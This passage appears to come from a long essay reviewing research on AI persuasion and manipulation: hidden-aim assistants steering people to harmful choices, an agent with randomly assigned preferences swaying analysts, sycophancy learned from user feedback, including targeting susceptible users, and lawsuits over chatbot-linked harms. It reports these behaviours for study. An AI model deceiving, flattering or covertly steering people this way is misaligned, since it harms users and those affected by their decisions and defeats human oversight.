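Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent Claude and GPT models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation, whereas Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. A model that refuses to argue for extreme positions can therefore still readily argue for ordinary falsehoods.

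Telling a model to be accurate and training it to refuse deceptive requests don't require a network connection, so both could protect the readers of an isolated system. But they mainly address cases where a person tells an honest model to mislead. A misaligned model might ignore the instruction to be accurate, and a well-meaning one can follow it only as far as it knows what is true, because it can't look up what has changed since its training.

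### An assistant with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the AI an aim that it hid from the user. Each of the 233 participants faced three made-up situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others decided how to handle a personal difficulty, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and one with hidden subscription costs, and the harmful ways of handling a difficulty included blaming oneself for everything.

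Participants rated the four options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The researchers had prepared three versions of the assistant:

- The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests.
- The second version had a hidden points system. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and nothing for the good one.
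- The third version had the same points system and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| Assistant | Purchases: changed for the worse | Purchases: changed for the better | Personal difficulties: changed for the worse | Personal difficulties: changed for the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
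| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Giving the AI a hidden aim raised the share of decisions that changed for the worse by roughly 30 percentage points. That share includes switches from one harmful option to another, so it overstates how often the AI turned good choices into bad ones. Some decisions also got worse with the neutral assistant, but because nobody decided without an AI, we can't tell whether the assistant caused those changes.

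The list of tactics made no clear difference to these results, which suggests that GPT-4o could work out for itself how to steer people. When it had the list, it mostly chose pleasant methods. It made the harmful option sound enjoyable, changed the subject when a drawback came up and presented disadvantages as benefits. It made up information in fewer than 4% of its replies, so a check for false statements would have missed most of what it did, as with the conspiracy theories.

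### Whether readers notice

Few participants said they suspected the assistant of having a hidden aim. More than three-quarters of those who talked to a manipulative version called it helpful. When participants described their overall impressions of the conversations about purchases, 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose assistant also had tactics. For conversations about personal difficulties, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

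The conspiracy experiments show that a misleading AI can make a better impression than an honest one. In the first experiment, people who talked to the AI that supported their theory rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the AI that opposed it. They also found it more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Participants rated the two AIs about equally unbiased. One likely reason for the better impression is that everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable, so an AI that opposed it had to contradict them. An organisation that judged an isolated system by reader satisfaction could therefore favour one that misled its readers.

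Readers did better in an earlier experiment that gave them repeated chances to catch the AI being wrong. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not help them, and they weren't allowed to search the web.

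People working alone got 70% of the answers right. This rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%. Arguing for the wrong answer seems to have had the larger effect, but a score of 70% can fall much further than it can rise. In proportion, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and made wrong about 22% of those that would have been right. Prior knowledge gave people some protection, and participants in the conspiracy experiments had less of this protection because the researchers had chosen people who were unsure.

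The quiz takers also learned to resist Claude's false arguments. Their agreement with those arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their agreement with its true ones showed no clear decline. When a quiz taker stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, agreement with Claude afterward dropped from 73% to 61%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Claude still led the human persuaders on the tenth question, but its lead had shrunk from about 13 points on the first question to about four.

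Other models of that period may not have shared Claude's lead over people. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the research available before the contests with debaters and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people.

How much people learn may depend on how often the AI lies. About half of Claude's arguments in the quiz were for wrong answers, so people had many chances to catch it. They would have almost no chance to catch a system that gave them good advice for a year and misled them once, and the trust it had earned might make that lie more effective. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, although frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

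### Correcting a false belief

After the conversation, everyone whose AI had argued for a conspiracy theory received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points and ended six points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about the aircraft chemicals finished at 10%.

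The correction may not have undone all of the damage. People who had only heard the case against their theory ended 12 points below their starting level of belief, about six points lower than people who had first been misled by the AI and then corrected. In the second experiment the gap was nearly ten points. The comparison is rough because the correction addressed particular false claims, while the other conversation argued against the theory as a whole.

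The correction also had to come within minutes for ethical reasons, so these experiments don't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted or whether a correction would work as well a month later. Even a successful correction wouldn't undo what a person had already done while misled, such as a customer sending a payment or a doctor switching off a patient's machine.

It worked under conditions that an isolated system might not provide. The fresh copy of GPT-4o received the whole transcript, including the instructions to mislead, so it had a description of what to look for. A system with an aim of its own would have no such instructions in its transcript. In the second experiment, another copy of the same version of GPT-4o corrected the people the first had misled. This worked because the falsehoods came from the researchers' instructions, which the correcting copy didn't have to follow.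 If the falsehoods had come from the model's training, another copy might have repeated them or supported the same hidden aim. Several oracles with a shared aim would have the same weakness.

A correction therefore needs a source that doesn't depend on the system. Even if the system is air-gapped, the reader may still be able to search the web at home, ask a colleague who hasn't read the system's answers, or open a textbook. But secrecy rules may forbid him to discuss the question outside the room, and his colleagues may all have read the same output. If the system has designed something that no human could have designed, as in the story of Alice, no book or expert can confirm that the design is safe.

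In two of the experiments, participants had little way to check what the AI told them. The quiz takers could not search the web, and the purchases in Sabour and colleagues' experiment had no brand or product names to look up. The effects might have been smaller if participants had been able to check, although people who don't suspect anything have little reason to.

A warning during the conversation could give him that reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) explores an interface that shows users the manipulative tactics in an AI's replies as they chat, and measures the interface's success by how far users' beliefs shift. An isolated system could have such a monitor on the same closed network. To work against a misaligned model, the monitor would have to run on a different model and recognise true but misleading statements as well as lies.

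### Short sessions and borrowed aims

All of these effects come from brief encounters with little at stake. The typical conspiracy conversation lasted between five and ten minutes, the purchases were imaginary, and the quiz takers could lose only a small payment. Someone choosing a medicine for himself would probably be more careful than someone choosing for a fictional customer, but might also be more desperate for an answer.

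Costello and colleagues chose people with loosely held beliefs so that they could fairly compare persuasion in the two directions. They didn't test whether an AI could convert a firm sceptic. A gatekeeper with clear instructions is closer to such a sceptic, but an isolated system's readers will often be undecided about what they ask it, since otherwise they would have less reason to ask.

The researchers also gave the models their goals. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind project with 10,101 participants, distinguishes between how often a model uses manipulative methods and how those methods affect people. It tests models that have a hidden goal, both with and without instructions to manipulate. Like the persuasion contests, it can't show how likely a model is to acquire such a goal. That likelihood matters a great deal, because GPT-4o didn't need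 to be taught how to manipulate people once Sabour and colleagues had given it a reason to.

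## Analysts who rely on an AI assistant, including on isolated networks

The assistants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment steered people towards options that would have harmed them. Professional analysts, however, often choose among several reasonable options when they decide what to measure, which cases to compare and how to word a conclusion. An AI assistant that influences those choices can change a report's conclusion even if the report contains no false statements, and the person who acts on the report may never have talked to the AI. Some people who receive analysts' reports plan military operations, and AI assistants already run on the closed networks where they work.

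### Language models on classified networks

In May 2024, Microsoft deployed a language model "entirely divorced from the internet" for American intelligence agencies to use in analysing top-secret information, according to Fortune (2024). A senior Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to operate fully separated from the internet. The Stack describes the model as air-gapped and based on GPT-4. Microsoft isolated it to keep secrets from leaking, not to limit its influence on the analysts who read its output.

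In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI chatbot available on the US military's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. The military uses these networks for tasks such as mission planning and weapons targeting. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military used Claude during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

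Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several other companies to put their AI on classified networks. It said the technology would help combine data and support decisions in combat, but officials gave few details about how (Financial Express, *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*). In August, the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work only (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). By September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

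A classified network is not necessarily air-gapped, and a model on one may be able to use tools and files on other machines in the network. So these deployments don't all meet the strict definition of an isolated system. But people whose decisions can cause deaths read the model's output, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to study how they use it.

### An agent whose preferences came from a coin flip

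The most relevant experiment involved civilian analysts. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with separating causes from coincidences. Fifty of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code is an agent that can carry out tasks with several steps, such as writing and running a statistical analysis. Another 11 chose to work without AI, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

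Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), published with the paper on 27 October, examines the common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when an AI agent writes the code, runs the numbers and offers advice.

Participants analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advice programme had improved the farms' productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it. They also had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but participants didn't know this.

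According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions gave the agent its preferences but also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The agents with hidden aims in earlier experiments had no such limits.

The table combines the options with the agreement rates from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists most of the options.

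| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the data | Two ways of deciding how much each farm counts | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusting for differences in their levels, or comparing their changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative, or only those in the programme | 81% |

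On average, analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it. Assuming that nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched its preference.

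Even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option. Only 6% switched when the agent agreed with them, so few would have changed their minds without the agent's opposition.

KIberblick points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, which is the problem this experiment is about. But a 72-point effect is too large for a late registration to explain.

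### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. With only 50 people, that difference is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from about 10 points against the agent's preference to 45 points towards it.

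The researchers' statistical tests raise the same doubt. A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least as large as the observed one if the agent had no influence, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 for a simple comparison of recommendations, which also took account of an option to prolong the programme. The main analysis, which adjusted for some characteristics of the participants, gave 0.069. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only effects in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, putting them above 0.05.

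The researchers think the agent had less influence here because analysts already had a result in front of them. The cooperative had set a threshold of a 3% to 4% improvement in productivity, so an analyst who estimated 6% had a clear reason to recommend expansion regardless of the agent's position. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. They found an effect of 23 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

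But the estimate resulted from the four earlier decisions. Using only the preferences the coin flips had given the agent, the researchers tried to predict whether each analyst would recommend expanding or ending the programme. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm the result. If one does, the agent influenced the recommendation mostly indirectly, through earlier choices about method that looked less important.

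### How small choices add up

Suppose the programme improved productivity by 3.5%, and each of the four decisions moves the estimate up or down by half a percentage point. If all four raise it, the estimate is 5.5%, well above the cooperative's threshold, and if all four lower it, the estimate is 1.5%, well below the threshold. The two resulting reports would recommend opposite policies, even though both used accepted methods on real data.

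In the experiment, separate coin flips set the agent's preference on each decision, so its preferences often pulled the estimate in different directions and partly cancelled out. An agent aiming to expand the programme would favour whichever option raised the estimate every time. If analysts followed it at the rates in the table, and each decision was independent, they would choose its preferred option on all four decisions in 55% of reports, compared with 6% by chance, and on at least three in 91%, compared with 31% by chance.

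An AI could therefore skew an important decision without lying or being released from isolation. It would not need to persuade the decision-maker, because a minister or general usually reads a trusted analyst's summary, which no longer includes the rejected options.

Normal quality checks are unlikely to catch this. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), which examines how prior beliefs can influence an AI agent's data analysis, points out that an analysis can use standard methods, reasonable controls and reproducible code and still be unusual among the analyses that someone could have reported. A reviewer who reran the code would get the same number and find nothing wrong.

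A better check is to run every reasonable combination and see how much the result changes. Four decisions with two options each give only 16 combinations. AI could make this easier. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that AI analysts working on their own can cheaply reproduce the kind of variety that appears when many human teams study the same data, whereas organising dozens of research groups to do this takes months. The check still depends on somebody writing a fair list of reasonable options, and an agent with a preference could influence that list too.

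An AI assistant can also slant the wording of a report while leaving its numbers almost unchanged. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told Claude Code to select findings that supported a hypothesis. Its estimates barely changed, but its written conclusions almost always presented the evidence as supporting the hypothesis. A specialist could notice this by comparing the conclusions with the figures, but a busy official might read only the conclusions and miss it.

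### Where a preference could come from

Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately gave their agent preferences strong enough to measure. An ordinary agent might have weaker preferences, or none on a given question. The experiment therefore shows how readily analysts follow an agent that takes a side, but not how often agents take sides. It also covered only one task, one profession and one model.

On a real network, whoever writes an agent's instructions could give it a preference, as the researchers did. A misaligned model might favour options that served its own aims. Training could also leave a model with preferences that nobody chose. The researchers warn that such preferences could influence policy and the direction of research, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

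There is some evidence for this last possibility. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments that gave unmodified agents identical numbers with different descriptions. For example, the same election data was labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. The description changed how some agents did the analysis, and in some settings they behaved like people who reason towards a conclusion they already favour. Using background knowledge about a country can be good statistics, since the same irregularity may be more suspicious in one place than another. It becomes a problem when the reader believes the conclusion came only from the data.

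*Inference after coding agents* (2026) is more reassuring. It found no clear sign that Claude selected results for being striking, and Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding. Hiding the variable names and the origin of the data made little difference, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove that Claude models are resistant. In one test, two other AI models judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound.

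A high rate of sound analyses suggests that the agent makes few errors. It provides little evidence about the agent's preferences, because both options in each of the coin-flip decisions were also sound. An agent could pass every such review while always choosing whichever defensible method led to the same policy.

A model's unintended preferences would matter most if many analysts shared them. Two human analysts with different training may lean in different directions, and readers can see from their disagreement that the evidence is weak. If both use the same model, they may agree because of the model, making their report look better supported than it is. Mediafax reports that the researchers raise this concern about science, public policy and the evaluation of AI systems for safety. Requiring several analysts to agree is a weaker safeguard when they all use the same model. A military that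 relied on one approved model on its classified network would be especially vulnerable.

### What analysts noticed

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least some of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced the people who thought the recommendation was mostly the agent's. Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

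This is less damning than it first appears, because someone who asks why you measured yield per hectare wants a reason, and you might give a good one without mentioning who first suggested it. The researchers don't claim to know whether participants were convinced or just went along. Either way, a supervisor reads a sensible justification in the analyst's words and can't tell that a coin flip would have produced the opposite one. Asking analysts whether the AI influenced them would miss much of the influence, so an organisation would need a log of what the agent recommended and when.

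### When people question the model, or stop checking it

An analyst who doubts an AI's answer can ask it to explain itself, but the AI may respond with more persuasion. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied management consultants who used GPT-4 to work on a business problem. When consultants checked its claims, pointed out mistakes or objected, GPT-4 often tried harder to persuade them that its answer was right, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". The model was already old when they published, and they couldn't tell from conversation records how many consultants would have decided differently if GPT-4 had admitted its mistakes. But the pattern weakens the idea that an expert can check an AI just by challenging it. On a closed network, where checking other sources takes more effort, the analyst may be more tempted to rely on the model's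 defence of its answer.

Many people won't question an AI assistant's output at all. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite conflicting evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A number or label on a screen can be enough to cause this bias, without any persuasion.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the experiment most often cited in discussions of national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI or a human. People with no knowledge of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make staff trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.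 But the participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to officers who have trained for years and whose mistakes could kill people.

TecnoAndroid describes five experiments in which Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi gave 3,132 people hard questions with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Participants could always say they didn't know, but they did so far less often when they had a suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped. These people were answering questions beyond their knowledge, whereas the coin-flip participants were working in their own field. An intelligence analyst may be in either position, depending on the question.

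Workload and habit make checking harder. Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their AI agents produced, according to Inc. Russia. The same article cites a Drexel University professor who says that when AI works reliably for months, the person overseeing it learns that checking rarely changes anything. Everyone still expects that person to step in when the AI eventually fails.

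### The case for following the agent

TecnoAndroid objects to the gloomier readings of the coin-flip experiment, arguing that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's judgement. The agent made an honest case for a reasonable option. An analyst with no strong view lost no expected accuracy by accepting it, and one who had a view may have heard a point he had missed. People might follow a respected colleague just as often, and the experiment had no human adviser for comparison.

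The agent also seems to have been useful. The median time to finish was 65 minutes for analysts who used it and 90 minutes for those who didn't. Three of the 50 who used it made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who didn't. The researchers warn against crediting the AI with the whole difference, because participants chose whether to use it and those who worked alone had less experience on average. Even so, if an agency banned such assistants to protect its analysts' independence, its reports might take longer and contain more mistakes, which can also start wars.

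This defence is strongest for one analyst making one choice. It is weaker if the agent favours the same side every time, because individually reasonable choices can form an unreasonable pattern. It is also weaker for decisions about what matters rather than what is true. Whether a cooperative should prioritise yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost depends on whether it is short of land or money. Analysts can't settle that with statistics, yet they followed the agent most often on this decision, at 92%. The differences between the four decisions may be due to chance, but the analysts clearly didn't reserve this one for themselves or the client.

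The researchers suggest that agents present the arguments for both options and ask for the expert's view before giving their own, and that organisations decide in advance which decisions people must make themselves. Asking for the expert's view first may help less than it seems to, because 60% of analysts who had taken a side still switched when the agent disagreed. But it would leave a record of the disagreement, which someone else could examine before acting on the report. Presenting both cases addresses the problem more directly, provided the agent argues equally well for the option it doesn't favour.

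## Psychological harm to users in long conversations

In a long private conversation with a chatbot, the person at risk is the user. In the coin-flip experiment, a skewed report would hurt the people affected by the decision rather than the analysts. Since 2024, families and former users have blamed chatbots for suicides, a killing and episodes of psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality and may hold delusions (false beliefs that persist despite the evidence). Many of the claims concern GPT-4o, the model that users campaigned to keep.

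### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

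OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no pre-launch check specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

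The withdrawn version was available for only about four days, so it can't have caused most of the reported harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. Bowen Wan, an engineer whose parents are also suing, died in February 2026. Both had used other versions of GPT-4o. The version that OpenAI restored was less sycophantic than the one it withdrew, but not necessarily safe for everyone.

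### How a model learns to please

When developers reward a model for answers that people prefer, anything that wins approval becomes more common in its replies, including agreement with false beliefs. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

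A hypothetical example shows why training can favour this. Suppose 60% of ordinary users approve of an honest reply and 40% approve of a flattering one. Among the susceptible 2% of users, suppose 30% approve of the honest reply and 90% approve of the flattering one.

| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 59.4% |
| Flatters everyone | 41.0% |
| Flatters only the susceptible 2% | 60.6% |

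The third behaviour scores best, so training pushes the model towards it if the model can tell the two groups apart. But average approval is only 1.2 points higher than with honesty, a difference a developer could easily overlook, and a tester who isn't susceptible would see nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues also tried safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. However, they tested only simulated users. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT singled out susceptible people, and OpenAI has admitted only that it became more eager to please users in general.

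### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Eight American states also sued on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable design leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the cases consolidated by a California court. Five of these eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

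The complaints describe several kinds of harm:

- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports claims that ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis and failed to direct him to professional help.
- Wan's parents say that GPT-4o gave her a plan for stopping her epilepsy medication that no doctor had approved, and told her not to mention it at an appointment. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.
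- Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say that three months of conversation about philosophy turned towards nihilism, and that nobody alerted them when he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, 23 days before he died (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account).
- Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months and caused them to suffer psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

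These accounts come from the plaintiffs, who choose which parts of a conversation to quote. In the Raine case, OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm to the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. It has pointed out that Wan used a model it no longer offers. That response is harder to make in Habib's case, because OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT more than six weeks before the conversation in which he asked about ending his life.

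### What the courts have decided

Court rulings have mostly been about which claims can go ahead, and where. The earliest important one came in a case against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Megan Garcia sued it and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The judge let her claim over a defective product go ahead but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Futurism reports that the judge also found the companies had failed to explain why a language model's words count as speech, which American law strongly protects.

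The companies agreed to settle that case in January 2026, and the court dismissed it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the agreement in principle covered several families. Because the case was settled, there was no verdict on whether the chatbot caused a death.

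In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit over Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself continue alongside a similar state case, ruling only that the state case might not settle every issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked for about three weeks. His former girlfriend had alleged that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her and that he used it to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The judge issued the order as an emergency measure and did not find that ChatGPT had caused the delusions.

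In late November 2026, OpenAI also asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a mass shooting, arguing that the law does not allow such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). None of these rulings establishes that a chatbot caused a user's death or illness.

### How common the warning signs are

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied these shares by the company's figure of 800 million weekly users to estimate the number of people. The table shows the same calculation for each sign.

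| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also warns that the detection method produces false alarms, which matter a great deal when the problems it detects are so rare. If it wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people. But the method may also miss people who hide their distress or express it in unusual ways.

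The table also doesn't show cause. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many of them would be in crisis even if it never harmed anyone. OpenAI's figures show how many people may be vulnerable to a bad reply, but not how many have been harmed by one.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300, or roughly 1,150 conversations, had severe potential for what the paper calls reality distortion, meaning that the exchange could leave the user with a seriously false view of the world. This is a rate per conversation, not per person, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure. The researchers also usually couldn't see what the user did afterwards.

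They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices. People who seemed to have acted on a false belief still rated those conversations favourably. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, OpenAI announced several remedies, including giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret the flattery, but it won't help when someone remains grateful to the chatbot for confirming a delusion.

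### Trials of daily use

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than usage statistics, and several have followed chatbot users for weeks. The results are mixed.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, but this difference shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

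In one trial, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, covering 3,532 people, that varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. A month of heavy use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social wellbeing. Wanting something more while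 enjoying it less is a common feature of dependence, though the trial didn't find that the participants became ill.

A chatbot built for treatment did much better. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either four weeks with the chatbot, Therabot, or a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, clearly more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that people using a chatbot on their own don't have. But a therapeutic purpose alone doesn't make a chatbot safe. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) mentions one meant to help people with eating disorders that told a person with anorexia how to cut calories.

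None of these trials was large enough to detect rare, severe harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting that chatbot use had doubled that rate, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group. A trial can therefore find no average harm even if the chatbot occasionally contributes to a psychotic episode.

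### Clinical evidence

Doctors' records can reveal rare cases that trials miss. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports a search of the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The search found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because doctors rarely ask about chatbots and don't write down everything they hear. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient discussed a delusion with a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot made it worse.

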